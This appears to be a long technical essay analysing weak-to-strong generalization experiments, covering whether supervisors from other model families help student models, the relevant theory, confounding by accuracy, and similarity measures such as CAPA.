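| Pairs | Only supervisor right | Only ceiling model right |
|---|---|---|
| Same family (3 pairs) | 41.3% | 72.6% |
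| Different families, without phi-2 (6 pairs) | 40.7% | 72.8% |
| phi-2 as supervisor (3 pairs) | 46.2% | 69.3% |

The first two rows are a fair comparison. Each of the three supervisors and three students appears once in the first row and twice in the second, so a model that does well with every partner raises both averages equally. The rows differ by less than a point in both columns.

A difference that small could easily be chance. Only about 145 of a task's 5,000 test questions are ones that the supervisor alone gets right. Even in an average over 15 tasks, the sampling error for a single pair is at least a point. A shared family therefore makes no visible difference to how often students get these questions right or avoid their supervisors' mistakes.

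The choice of student matters more than the choice of supervisor. Excluding phi-2, Gemma-2-9B averaged 46% in cases where only the supervisor was right, compared with 40% for Llama-3.1-8B and 36% for Qwen2.5-7B. Changing the supervisor moved each student's result by only about 2 points. The supervisor from the student's own family gave the highest figure for Qwen and Llama and the lowest for Gemma.

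Phi-2's students did best where only the supervisor was right, but worst where only the ceiling model was right. When phi-2 was right and the ceiling model wrong, its students gave phi-2's answer 46% of the time, compared with 41% for the other cross-family pairs. When phi-2 was wrong and the ceiling model right, they gave phi-2's answer 31% of the time, compared with 27%. They seem to have followed phi-2 more closely in general, so the 46% doesn't show that phi-2 had more useful complementary knowledge to pass on.

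Each pair is also scored on different questions, because the questions are grouped by whether that pair's supervisor and ceiling model get them right. A supervisor from another family might be right on more of the questions that the ceiling model gets wrong. The student could then learn more in total, even at the same rate per question. The published figures for each pair give only the rates, so they can't rule this out.

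### Mistakes the student doesn't learn

Most theories of weak-to-strong generalization concern the second reason, that the student may fail to learn some of its supervisor's mistakes. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's improvement to its misfit, which is how far its predictions still differ from the supervisor's labels after training. They prove that

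$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}.$$

If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3, where all three are average squared differences.

The proof assumes that the models predict numbers rather than classes, and that the student has unlimited weak labels and finds the best fit to them among a set of possible functions. It also assumes that this set contains the correct function and is convex, which means that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. The set is convex if the student's features stay fixed and training changes only a final linear layer.

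In the geometric argument, each possible function is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the error of one relative to the other. Training takes the student to the point closest to the supervisor within the set of functions it can learn. Because this set is convex and contains the truth, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras's theorem, the supervisor's error is then at least the student's error plus the misfit, which is the squared distance between the student and the supervisor.

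Li and Cai's formula for linear students is consistent with this explanation. If the student can represent the truth, the misfit is exactly the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent. Charikar and colleagues' guarantee becomes weaker when the student can only approximate the truth or has a limited number of labels.

Charikar and colleagues point out that Burns and colleagues had already seen larger gains where students disagreed more with their supervisors. But the theorem doesn't cover classification, and the language tasks in the studies by Burns and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues involve classification.

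When a student and its supervisor disagree on a two-option question, the student has either corrected a mistake or made a new one. The student's lead in accuracy is the number of corrections minus the number of new mistakes, so it can't exceed the number of disagreements, and disagreement doesn't guarantee a lead. Judging by the four-way split, the students disagreed with their supervisors on roughly 12% of test questions, and about two thirds of these disagreements were corrections.

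A large misfit alone isn't a good enough reason to choose a supervisor. Suppose one supervisor has an error of 5 and a misfit of 2, and another an error of 9 and a misfit of 5. The second supervisor's student is guaranteed a larger improvement on its supervisor, but its error could be as high as 4, compared with 3 for the first supervisor's student. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the supervisor with the smallest error minus misfit.

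They tried this rule with eight small transformers that supervised MolBERT, a larger model for predicting the properties of molecules. On one of the three datasets, about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the rule picked the supervisor whose student did best (an error of 1.07, compared with 1.24 for the worst student). But that supervisor was also the largest of the eight, so choosing by size would have picked the same one. The rule also needs some correct labels, because it uses the supervisor's true error.

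The supervisors and the student, MolBERT, were all pretrained on the same collection of molecules, so the misfit in this experiment didn't depend on a difference in pretraining data. The supervisors were much smaller and trained for 2 passes through the data instead of 100, and these differences were enough to produce errors that MolBERT didn't learn.

Disagreement helps only if the student can represent the correct answers well. In simulations, Charikar and colleagues swapped the models' roles, so that an eight-layer network supervised a two-layer one. The misfit between them then matched how much worse the student was than its supervisor. The same happened with the original roles when both networks had little pretraining data, because the smaller network had learned better features. If a supervisor from another family has better features for a task than the larger student does, their disagreements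 may mostly be the student's mistakes.

### Why some errors average out

Dong and colleagues give an example that helps explain why a student might not learn its supervisor's error. A model could recognize a car's brand from its logo or from the car's design. Suppose the supervisor relies on design, and a few bad labels have taught it to give the wrong brand for some cars with sloping roofs. A student that relies on logos can't connect these mistakes with roof shape. If many brands make such cars, the wrong labels are spread across many logos, and the correct labels outnumber them for each logo. With enough examples, the student learns the right brand for each logo.

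A student that also paid attention to roofs could learn the mistake, and more examples would reinforce it. The logo student could learn it too if most of the cars with sloping roofs come from one brand, because the mistake would then correlate with that brand's logo. So the student's features must be both different from the supervisor's and unrelated to the supervisor's errors.

In the theory, *d*<sub>w</sub> is again the number of feature directions the supervisor relies on, and *d*<sub>sw</sub> is the overlap with the student's. If the student uses *d*<sub>s</sub> directions and trains on *N* weak labels, the errors that come from noise are proportional to

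$$\text{supervisor: } d_w, \qquad \text{student: } d_{sw} + \frac{d_s}{N}\,(d_w - d_{sw}).$$

More weak labels shrink only the student's second term, which is the noise from directions that the two models don't share.

With the numbers from Dong and colleagues' simulations (*d*<sub>w</sub> = 200 and *d*<sub>s</sub> = 100), the supervisor's noise is 200 on this scale. The table shows the formula's results for the student with two numbers of weak labels.

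| Overlap | 1,000 weak labels | 10,000 weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 12 |
| 90 | 101 | 91 |

Ten times as many labels remove more than half of the remaining noise when the overlap is small, but only a tenth of it when the overlap is large. When *N* is large, the formula gives a minimum PGR of about 1 − *d*<sub>sw</sub>/*d*<sub>w</sub>. The full version of this bound is lower if either model can't represent the task perfectly, and the reduction is greater when the labels contain little noise.

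In the simulations with an overlap of 90, the student still beat its supervisor, but it did worse than a copy of itself trained directly on the small set of noisy labels used to train the supervisor. A developer with such a similar supervisor would have done better to train the student on those labels.

Experiments by Dong and colleagues provide some support for the theory. They added noise to real datasets for estimating ages from faces, classifying colored digits and judging the sentiment of movie reviews. In all three cases, PGR rose as the supervisor's training labels became noisier. This suggests that students average out some of their supervisors' errors, although it doesn't show which supervisors are best.

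Dong and colleagues also compared several supervisors of the same student in the digit and movie-review experiments. PGR tended to be higher when the ratio of overlap to *d*<sub>w</sub> was lower. Both experiments have a problem similar to the face experiment's, because nothing matches one model's features with the other's. For the digits, the reported overlaps are within 8% of what randomly matched features would give.

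For the movie reviews, four BERT models of different sizes supervised Electra, another language model. The estimated overlap fell from 81 for the smallest supervisor to 8.5 for the largest, so the results could reflect the supervisor's size instead of its similarity to the student. The ratio was at most 1.2% for all four supervisors. Under the simplified formula, every student should therefore recover nearly the whole gap, so overlap could explain almost none of the differences between them.

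It is also unclear how much of a typical supervisor's error comes from noise. The supervisors in Goel and colleagues' study were wrong on about 21% of questions. If retraining changes 11% of their answers too, it would correct roughly a quarter of these mistakes. The other three quarters would remain, so they probably come more from the supervisors' features or from hard questions than from the particular examples the supervisors trained on. Dong and colleagues' argument for choosing an unlike supervisor applies mainly to the quarter that retraining would correct.

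### What the supervisor can't represent

Xue and colleagues focus on errors that the supervisor makes because its features leave out part of the task. They measure how far the weakly trained student's predictions are from those of the ceiling model. If *y* is the list of correct answers to *n* questions, the average squared difference is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\bigl\| P_s\,(I - P_w)\, y \bigr\|^2.$$

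*P*<sub>w</sub> keeps the part of the correct answers *y* that the supervisor's main features can express, so (*I* − *P*<sub>w</sub>)*y* is the part they can't express. *P*<sub>s</sub> then keeps the part of this remainder that the student could have expressed. The result is what the student could have learned from correct labels but doesn't learn from this supervisor.

Like the other theories, this one treats fine-tuning as fitting a linear function to fixed features. It also assumes that the training examples give a reliable picture of each model's main features, and that the remaining features either have no strong pattern or have very little effect.

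One of Xue and colleagues' examples includes both an error that the student copies and one that it avoids. The correct answer *y* is a random number with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The student has a feature equal to *y*, but the supervisor's only useful feature is a mixture of *y* and unrelated noise. With 60% of the feature's variance coming from *y*, the supervisor learns to predict

$$0.6\,y + 0.49 \times \text{noise}.$$

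The supervisor's average squared error is 0.40, of which 0.16 comes from giving *y* too little weight and 0.24 from the noise. The noise is unrelated to the student's main feature, so the student's predictions on new examples leave it out. But the student does learn to predict 0.6*y*, because every label includes it. The student's error is therefore 0.16, while with correct labels it would be close to zero. More labels from the same supervisor wouldn't reduce this error.

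The student in this example also has many random features, which let it match the weak labels almost perfectly during training, including their noise. What it learns from those features doesn't carry over to new examples. Something similar may explain why the students in Goel and colleagues' study repeated more of their supervisors' mistakes on training questions than on test questions.

In the example, the supervisor differs from its student in two ways. Its feature contains noise that the student's main feature lacks, which does little harm. It also captures *y* less well than the student does, which limits what the student learns. Dong and colleagues mostly leave out this second problem by assuming that the supervisor can represent the task almost perfectly. If the supervisor could miss important parts of the task, a small overlap with the student could be a bad sign.

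Xue and colleagues' experiments suggest that such gaps matter in practice. Their estimate needs no labels and is based on the largest gap the formula allows between the student and the ceiling model. When 150 small transformers of three sizes supervised MolBERT, the estimate predicted the student's error in more detail than the supervisor's size did.

In the experiment with Qwen-7B as the student, the number of activations predicted the student's error poorly among supervisors with up to 8,000 activations, so the estimate isn't just another measure of size. But it has adjustable settings, including how strong a feature must be to count as a main feature.

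A supervisor from another family could be better or worse, depending on how it differs from the student. Suppose a student that has learned a lot about chemistry has to answer chemistry questions. A supervisor whose pretraining included little chemistry would be very different from the student, but would probably fail to teach it much of what it could have learned. A supervisor that knows chemistry well and makes most of its mistakes for reasons unrelated to the student's features would be much more useful. Overall measures of similarity such as CAPA don't distinguish these two kinds of difference.

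The supervisor's training data can also cancel the benefit of its being unlike the student. In Liu and colleagues' theory of misleading backgrounds, the student's features separate the object in a photograph from its background more clearly than the supervisor's features, which mix the two. But the student's gain tends to shrink as the difference between the shares of unusual backgrounds in the two models' training data grows.

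Liu and colleagues propose following the ordinary weak-to-strong training with a second round that uses only the examples the student is most confident about. This remedy doesn't require knowing which photographs are unusual, and it consistently improved results across ten pairs of models. That suggests some failures come from the training data and not from a poor match between supervisor and student.

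### Would several unlike supervisors help?

Using several supervisors might reduce the errors a student copies from any one of them. Charikar and colleagues suggest that combining different weak models might bring the student's gain close to the sum of its misfits with each one. They don't test this, and it can't be true in every case. If two supervisors each have an error of 5 and the student's misfit with each is 3, the misfits add up to 6, but the student can't improve on an error of 5 by more than 5.

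The linear version of the theory gives a more modest estimate. Suppose the student can represent 2 of each supervisor's 5 units of error, so training on either supervisor alone leaves it with an error of 2. Training on the average of their labels lowers its error to 1 if the errors it can represent are unrelated, because they partly cancel. If those errors are identical, its error stays at 2.

Majority voting on two-option questions also helps more when the supervisors make mistakes on different questions. Three supervisors that are each right 80% of the time would together be right on 89.6% of questions if their errors were independent, but on only 80% if they all made the same mistakes.

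In both cases, the supervisors need to differ from one another, and differing from the student doesn't guarantee that. Three models from one family could share many errors even if the student comes from another family. Choosing supervisors from several families would help if their errors are less alike, but it wouldn't remove mistakes they all make because a question is hard. To find out how much family matters, researchers could compare a group of supervisors from one family with an equally accurate group from several families, using the same student and the same rule for combining the labels.

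## Could differences in ability produce the same pattern?

Differences in ability could account for most of the link that Goel and colleagues found between low similarity and large gains. When the initial student does badly on a task, its answers differ widely from the supervisor's, and it has more room to improve. The link would then appear even if students learned nothing extra from supervisors unlike themselves. Ability also affects PGR, because students from different families have different ceilings.

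### Two tasks and a shared baseline

Similarity and gain both depend on the initial student. Suppose a student hasn't yet learned how to do a two-option task, so it guesses. It is right about half the time whether or not the supervisor is right, so κ is near 0 whichever family the supervisor comes from. CAPA (κ<sub>p</sub>) is exactly 0 if the student assigns 50% to each option on every question.

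The table compares an invented task of this kind with one that the student already does well.

| | Initial student | Weak supervisor | Trained student | κ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar task | 55% | 80% | 82% | 0 | 27 points |
| Familiar task | 85% | 86% | 87% | 0.64 | 2 points |

On the familiar task, both models are wrong on 10 of every 100 questions, only the student is wrong on 5, and only the supervisor is wrong on 4. They agree on 91% of questions, whereas two models with the same error rates but independent errors would agree on about 75%.

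Suppose also that, on both tasks, training on correct labels would have taught the student to answer every question the supervisor gets right. The supervisor then has no complementary knowledge to pass on, but the student still gains far more on the task where the models are less similar. On that task, 25 of the 27 points it gains only bring it level with the supervisor.

A large difference in accuracy also limits how similar two models can be. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) shows that if two accuracies differ by *d*, then

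$$\kappa \le \frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2}.$$

The upper limit on κ is 0.80 when the accuracies differ by 10 points and 0.53 when they differ by 25. Given the accuracies in the unfamiliar task, κ could not exceed 0.47 even if the student were wrong on every question the supervisor gets wrong. Klein and colleagues say their concerns about error consistency, including this one, also apply to CAPA.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they ask whether patients with worse initial measurements improve more. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, call this problem mathematical coupling. The change is the final value minus the initial value, so an unusually low initial value makes the change larger. If the two values are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the correlation between the initial value and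 the change is −1/√2, or about −0.71. Many trials seemed to show that blood-pressure drugs worked better in patients with very high blood pressure, but this pattern disappeared under more suitable analyses.

The same arithmetic applies to a student's accuracy before and after training. If accuracy after training were unrelated to accuracy before it and had half the standard deviation across tasks, the correlation between starting accuracy and gain would be −0.89. If similarity tends to rise with starting accuracy, it would also tend to fall as gains rise, even though the two are different measures.

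Goel and colleagues avoid one form of this problem. They measure similarity on the validation set and gain on the test set, so a student that does badly on one set of questions by chance doesn't distort both figures. Chiolero and colleagues describe a similar remedy, in which researchers take a second measurement close to the first. But separate questions help only with sampling error. A student that really starts out guessing will have low similarity on the validation set and a lot to gain on the test set.

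### What the control for accuracy removes

Goel and colleagues control for the accuracy gap, meaning the supervisor's initial lead over the student. This shrinks the correlation between similarity and gain from −0.85 to −0.35. These two figures show how much the gap matters. Write *r*<sub>sd</sub> for the correlation between similarity and the gap, and *r*<sub>gd</sub> for the correlation between gain and the gap. By the standard formula for partial correlation,

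$$-0.35 = \frac{-0.85 - r_{sd}\,r_{gd}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sd}^2)(1-r_{gd}^2)}}.$$

The product *r*<sub>sd</sub>*r*<sub>gd</sub> is the correlation we would see between similarity and gain if the accuracy gap were their only connection. For the formula to hold, this product must lie between −0.77 and −0.85. The accuracy gap alone is therefore enough to produce a correlation of −0.77 or stronger.

Controlling for the gap might also remove part of a real effect. The gap is the share of questions that only the supervisor gets right minus the share that only the student gets right. When the supervisor alone gets many questions right, the gap tends to be large, and controlling for it attributes the resulting gain to the gap. If two pairs have the same gap but one disagrees more, both shares must be higher in that pair by the same amount. The −0.35 therefore comes from comparing pairs that have the same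 gap but differ in how many questions only one model gets right.

The control removes only linear relationships, so other effects of ability can remain. In these four invented runs, similarity and gain both depend only on the accuracy gap.

| Accuracy gap | Similarity | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.60 | 2 points |
| 10 points | 0.25 | 14 points |
| 20 points | 0.10 | 22 points |
| 30 points | 0.05 | 26 points |

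Similarity falls quickly at first and then levels off, and gain rises in much the same way. Subtracting the best straight line from each leaves only the curved parts, whose correlation is the partial correlation, −0.99. The real relationships are probably less curved, but a weaker curve would be enough to produce −0.35.

The control also doesn't account for how much room the student has to improve. Suppose the supervisor scores 64% and the student 60% on one task, and they score 96% and 92% on another. The gap is 4 points on both tasks, but the student can gain up to 40 points on the first and only 8 on the second. The student is also closer to guessing on the first task, so it will probably be less similar to the supervisor there. Controlling for the student's initial accuracy as well as the gap would correct for much of this.

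Another option is to divide the gain by the room for improvement. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) does this to compare improvements on question types that start at different levels. In the invented tasks at the start, the student gains 27 of a possible 45 points on the unfamiliar task (60%) and 2 of a possible 15 on the familiar one (13%), so the difference shrinks but doesn't disappear. As a further check, the same paper compares the question type under study with another that starts about equally low. A similar check for weak-to-strong training would compare tasks where the student starts at the same accuracy but differs in its similarity to the supervisor.

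### The supervisors left out

Goel and colleagues dropped three of their original seven supervisors, SmolLM 1.7B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, after finding that training made some students less accurate on some tasks. On those tasks, the supervisor was less accurate than the student had been before training. Dropping the three models removed nine supervisor-student pairs, two within a family and seven across families.

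This makes sense if the supervisor is supposed to represent an expert, and the paper reports it openly. But the decision depended on the results, and the missing runs probably include many that would have weakened the correlation. κ is the same whichever model is more accurate, but gain depends heavily on which one is. If a student that is 80% accurate trains on labels from a supervisor that is 55% accurate, κ may again be near 0, but now the student is likely to get worse.

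The team also dropped HellaSwag, where both supervisors and students often scored below 60%. When two models are both close to guessing, their κ is near 0, and a student can't be expected to learn much from labels that are barely better than chance. The next table adds an invented example of each kind of missing run.

| | Initial student | Weak supervisor | Trained student | κ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
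| Supervisor behind | 80% | 55% | 72% | 0 | −8 points |
| Both near chance | 54% | 56% | 57% | 0 | 3 points |

Together with the unfamiliar and familiar tasks from earlier, these give a correlation between similarity and gain of only −0.18.

The published correlation therefore applies to supervisors that are generally more accurate than the student before training. Developers would need some correct labels to check whether this is true of a given supervisor. When a person supervises a more capable model, the model could already be more accurate than the person. Low similarity would then be a poor reason to expect a gain.

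### How much information 180 runs contain

The 180 training runs share tasks and models, so they aren't independent. A task with unusually confusing questions would affect 12 runs, and a student that is unusually good at learning from imperfect labels would affect 60. The runs also share baselines, because each of the 45 combinations of a task and an initial student has one starting accuracy, which is used for four runs. If a baseline is 2 points too low by chance, all four gains are 2 points too high.

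A rough formula for how much the shared tasks matter is

$$\text{effective number of runs} = \frac{180}{1 + 11\,\rho_s\,\rho_g}.$$

Here ρ<sub>s</sub> and ρ<sub>g</sub> measure how alike the similarity scores and the gains are, respectively, for runs on the same task, after controlling for the accuracy gap. Each is 0 if runs on the same task are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are identical. Goel and colleagues say that similarity depends mostly on the task, so ρ<sub>s</sub> could be high. If ρ<sub>s</sub> were 0.8 and ρ<sub>g</sub> were 0.6, the 180 runs would carry about as much information as 29 independent ones. The 95% interval for the partial correlation would then be about −0.64 to 0.03, which just includes zero.

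This formula doesn't account for the shared models. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study whose measurements overlap in several ways, notes that ignoring such overlaps can make intervals too narrow. Researchers may need to resample tasks and models together instead of individual runs.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated a simpler case, in which a model answered groups of related questions. Correct standard errors were on average 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as those calculated as if every question were independent, depending on the size of the groups and how closely related their questions were. With the values assumed above, the standard error of the partial correlation would be about 2.7 times as large as for 180 independent runs.

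### How ceilings change PGR

PGR doesn't use the initial student as a baseline, but it depends on the student's ceiling, so a more capable student has to improve more to get the same PGR.

Guo and Yang's MMLU results come close to demonstrating directly that differences in ability could produce the same pattern. With Llama2-7B as supervisor, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B reached almost the same accuracy, 44.4% and 44.8%. But Llama3-8B's ceiling was 10 points higher, so its PGR was only 0.22, compared with 0.39 for Llama2-13B. Llama3-8B would have needed an accuracy of about 48.3% to match Llama2-13B's PGR.

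A lower PGR can mean that a student learned less from its supervisor, or that it had more knowledge left to bring out. In this example, the students differ almost entirely in their ceilings. Llama2-13B's higher PGR would be no reason to prefer it for accuracy, but it might still interest someone studying how well weak labels bring out a student's knowledge.

When the supervisor beats the student's ceiling, PGR has no meaning, but the formula still produces a number. For Mistral-7B supervising Llama3-8B on HellaSwag, it gives

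$$\frac{86.6 - 89.4}{89.1 - 89.4} \approx 9.3,$$

which looks like an extraordinary success even though the student did worse than its supervisor. On ETHICS, the formula gives about 7.8 for a student that finished 22.5 points behind its supervisor.

This is less likely within a family, where the smaller model is usually also the less capable one. Across families, a small model can easily outperform a larger or newer one on some tasks. If researchers leave out the cases where PGR is undefined, they remove some of the most accurate supervisors from the cross-family comparison. Reporting the supervisor's, student's and ceiling accuracies alongside PGR would at least let readers see when this happens.

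### Equal size, unequal ability

Researchers often choose supervisors and students by parameter count, which is a poor way to match ability across families. After training on correct labels in Guo and Yang's experiment, Llama2-7B scored 40.4% on MMLU and Mistral-7B scored 57.9%. A student that learned more from Mistral than from Llama 2 might have done so only because Mistral's labels were more accurate.

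More parameters don't guarantee more ability. As a student, Mistral-7B had higher ceilings than Llama2-13B, which has nearly twice as many parameters. Goel and colleagues dropped SmolLM 1.7B but kept Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is slightly smaller.

Matching models by family and size doesn't ensure equal ability, because later training also changes ability. Mandujano Reyes chose six models with similar scores, each with about 7 billion parameters, and compared them on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Mistral-7B-v0.1 was the most accurate, at 29.1%, and an instruction-tuned version of the same model was the least accurate, at 23.8%. A Qwen model and two Yi models fell in between.

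The scores also had standard errors of more than a percentage point, and only 3 of the 15 pairs of models differed clearly after a correction for multiple comparisons. Two supervisors can look equally accurate because the test is too small to show the difference. Even on Goel and colleagues' 5,000 test questions, two models with the same true accuracy of 80% could easily score a point apart.

### Matching the supervisors

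A fair test would keep the student and the task fixed and compare a supervisor from the student's own family with an equally accurate one from another family. The starting accuracy and ceiling would then be the same for both, so gain, PGR and final accuracy should all rank the supervisors in the same order. Any difference in the student's results couldn't come from the supervisors' accuracy, but it could come from something other than family, such as how confident the supervisors are.

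In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure, but only 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai leave testing this in real models to future work.

Two recent studies of distillation come close to this design, although their teachers are generally more capable than their students. *CompassOPD* (2026) trained a Qwen3-4B student on token probabilities from different teachers. The student kept improving with a Qwen3 teacher but soon stopped improving with a Qwen3.5 teacher. The teacher's ability doesn't seem to explain this, as the student's scores with a small and a large Qwen3.5 teacher differed by only 0.1 points. But the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 teachers weren't matched on accuracy, and both come from Alibaba, so this compares two generations of one developer's models.

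*In Good GRACEs* (2025) looks for the best teacher for a given student among models from several families. The students learned math from the teachers' written solutions. The paper scored each teacher on how varied its solutions were and how well they suited the student, and this combined score predicted the student's accuracy better than the teacher's own performance did. This supports the idea that a good teacher needs more than accuracy, but the study didn't isolate the effect of family by comparing equally accurate teachers.

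Flipping some of the better supervisor's labels at random would match the two supervisors' accuracy but bias the comparison. Burns and colleagues found that students largely ignore random errors, so the supervisor with flipped labels would look like the better teacher. Researchers could more safely match accuracy by choosing among several model sizes from each family, or by training the better supervisor on a smaller set of correct labels. A smaller set could also make its errors more random, so researchers should repeat the comparison, weakening the other family's supervisor instead. They should also match accuracy on each task, since two supervisors with the same average can differ widely on individual tasks.

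To separate family from general ability, every supervisor should teach every student, with several repetitions that use different random seeds. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) treats variation between tasks and variation between repeated runs as separate sources of uncertainty, and random seeds affect the latter through a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Researchers could then fit a model such as

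$$y = a_{\text{task, student}} + b_{\text{task, supervisor}} + c_{\text{pair}} + \beta F + \varepsilon.$$

Here *y* is the trained student's accuracy. The term *a* covers how good the student is at the task, including its starting accuracy and ceiling, and *b* covers how useful the supervisor's labels are to students in general. *F* is 1 if the two models share a family and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of sharing a family. The term *c* captures other reasons a particular pair might do better or worse, and ε is the variation between seeds. Replacing *F* with κ would test the effect of similarity instead of family.

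A pair might also do unusually well on one particular task. *DEPART* (2026), which compares seven models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, leaves out the corresponding effect because it has only one result for each combination and so can't distinguish the effect from noise. Goel and colleagues also report one run per combination. Repeating each run with different seeds would make it possible to estimate this effect.

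The number of families matters more than the number of runs. Three families give nine pairs, but only four independent comparisons after accounting for how good each supervisor and student is in general. Estimating β uses one, leaving three to estimate how much pairs vary for other reasons. Six families would leave 24. Training all 36 pairs on 15 tasks with three seeds would take 1,620 runs, nine times as many as Goel and colleagues reported.

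A first estimate wouldn't require new training. If phi-2 is excluded, Goel and colleagues' experiment already pairs every supervisor with every student across three families. The accuracies from those 135 runs would be enough to fit a simpler version of this model, although three families are too few for a precise estimate.

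## What do models of one family share, and how different are separate families?

Comparing same-family with cross-family pairs makes sense only if models in the same family have more in common. They usually do, but the difference varies widely. Within a family, a supervisor may be a cut-down version of its student, or the two may share little more than training data. Models from different developers may have trained on the same web pages or on each other's output, and they make many of the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate. Identical starting weights make the clearest difference. A model can pass a hidden trait to a copy of itself much more easily than to other models, including larger ones from its own family.

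### Data, weights and teachers

Goel and colleagues' three same-family pairs are related in different ways. The Llama supervisor began as a pruned copy (one with some weights removed) of its student, Llama-3.1-8B. Both Gemma models learned from a larger teacher model's predictions, and if they had the same teacher, both learned to imitate its mistakes. The two Qwen2.5 models are related in a more ordinary way, in that they share a tokenizer and much of their pretraining data.

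Distillation may make a supervisor's errors more like those of other models in its family, and it tends to make a small model more accurate than its size would suggest. Same-family and cross-family supervisors with the same number of parameters could therefore differ both in accuracy and in how similar their errors are to the student's.

Models from different families can also have a common source. Microsoft trained phi-2 partly on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and partly on web pages from RefinedWeb, a dataset released by the developer of the Falcon models. Phi-2 and a Falcon model would still count as a cross-family pair. NVIDIA's Mistral-NeMo-Minitron is derived from a Mistral model, but it would be in a different family from Mistral's own models if families were defined by developer.

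Models trained on the same data can be alike even if they don't share weights, as with the Pythia models in Wu and colleagues' comparison. Models labelled "same family" may share data, weights or teachers, so researchers would do better to record each of these separately.

### Leaked questions

Pretraining leakage can also affect comparisons between families. The 15 datasets in Goel and colleagues' experiment date from 2013 to 2020, years before the models, so the pretraining data could have included some of the test questions.

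Leaked test questions can change how similar two models look. Suppose two models would each get 70% of questions right, with independent errors, but each has memorized the answers to 20% of the questions. Both are then 76% accurate. If they have memorized the same questions, their error consistency rises from 0 to about 0.08. If they have memorized different ones, it falls to about −0.02. In both cases, they still answer the other questions as they did before.

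Leaked test questions can also distort the explanation for a student's gains. If only the supervisor has memorized a question, its knowledge seems to complement the student's, but the student can't learn that answer from labels on other questions. If only the student has memorized the question, its correct answer looks like successful elicitation. Models of one family are more likely to have seen the same leaked questions, but popular benchmarks can appear in any developer's web data.

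*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architectures as explanations. It also reports clusters of extreme values, a possible sign that some outcomes had leaked into the training data.

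These correlations are weaker evidence of shared mistakes than they seem. Each error is the model's forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose half the outcomes are "yes" and two models give unrelated random forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors still have a correlation of

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.86,$$

which is higher than any of the three correlations in the study.

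### A family with two architectures

The Falcon3 family, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, includes both a transformer and a Mamba model. A transformer can access every earlier token directly, while Mamba keeps a running summary of the text. Goel and colleagues compared both with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, choosing models whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the Mamba model's. The table shows their results on CAPA, which measures how similar two models are beyond what their accuracies predict.

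| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Among the base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, the two Falcon models, a transformer (Falcon3) and a Mamba model, are the most similar pair. After instruction tuning, Falcon3 is more similar to Llama and Mistral than to the Mamba model, but the Mamba model is still more similar to Falcon3 than to Llama or Mistral.

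Goel and colleagues suggest that training data and fine-tuning may matter more than architecture. Among the base models, the two Falcons are most alike despite their different architectures, which fits this suggestion. But the tuned transformers are more like each other than any of them is like Mamba. This could be an effect of architecture, though it is hard to tell with only one Mamba model in the comparison.

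Much of the increase in CAPA after instruction tuning may also come from higher confidence, because CAPA depends on models' confidence as well as their answers. Goel and colleagues found that base models' probabilities matched their accuracy fairly well on such questions, while tuned models were overconfident. On ten-option questions, two copies of a model that is right 35% of the time have a CAPA of about 0.07 if their confidence matches their accuracy, but about 0.78 if they give the same answers with 90% confidence.

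The base Falcons' 0.062 could therefore mean that they are very similar but have low confidence. Comparing pairs within one column of the table is safer than comparing the columns, although models in the same column may also differ in confidence.

### Similar mistakes across developers

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, then calculated each model's average CAPA with the models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend appeared in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and in most of the Big-Bench Hard tasks, and it was steeper among instruction-tuned models.

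This trend also appeared with error consistency and with a version of CAPA that ignores probabilities, so confidence can't fully explain it. Jensen–Shannon distance showed no clear trend. Part of the rise probably occurs because models that are close to guessing give nearly random answers, which have little in common. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, which makes difficulty less likely to be the main cause. But Jo and colleagues' results suggest that adjusting more fully for difficulty could make the models look considerably less alike.

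*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* separates the effects of accuracy and developer on how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It uses results for 349 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and 71 from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. The table shows the average rate of agreement and the paper's regression estimates of how much it changes with the models' characteristics.

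| | Open LLM Leaderboard | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement if they chose wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

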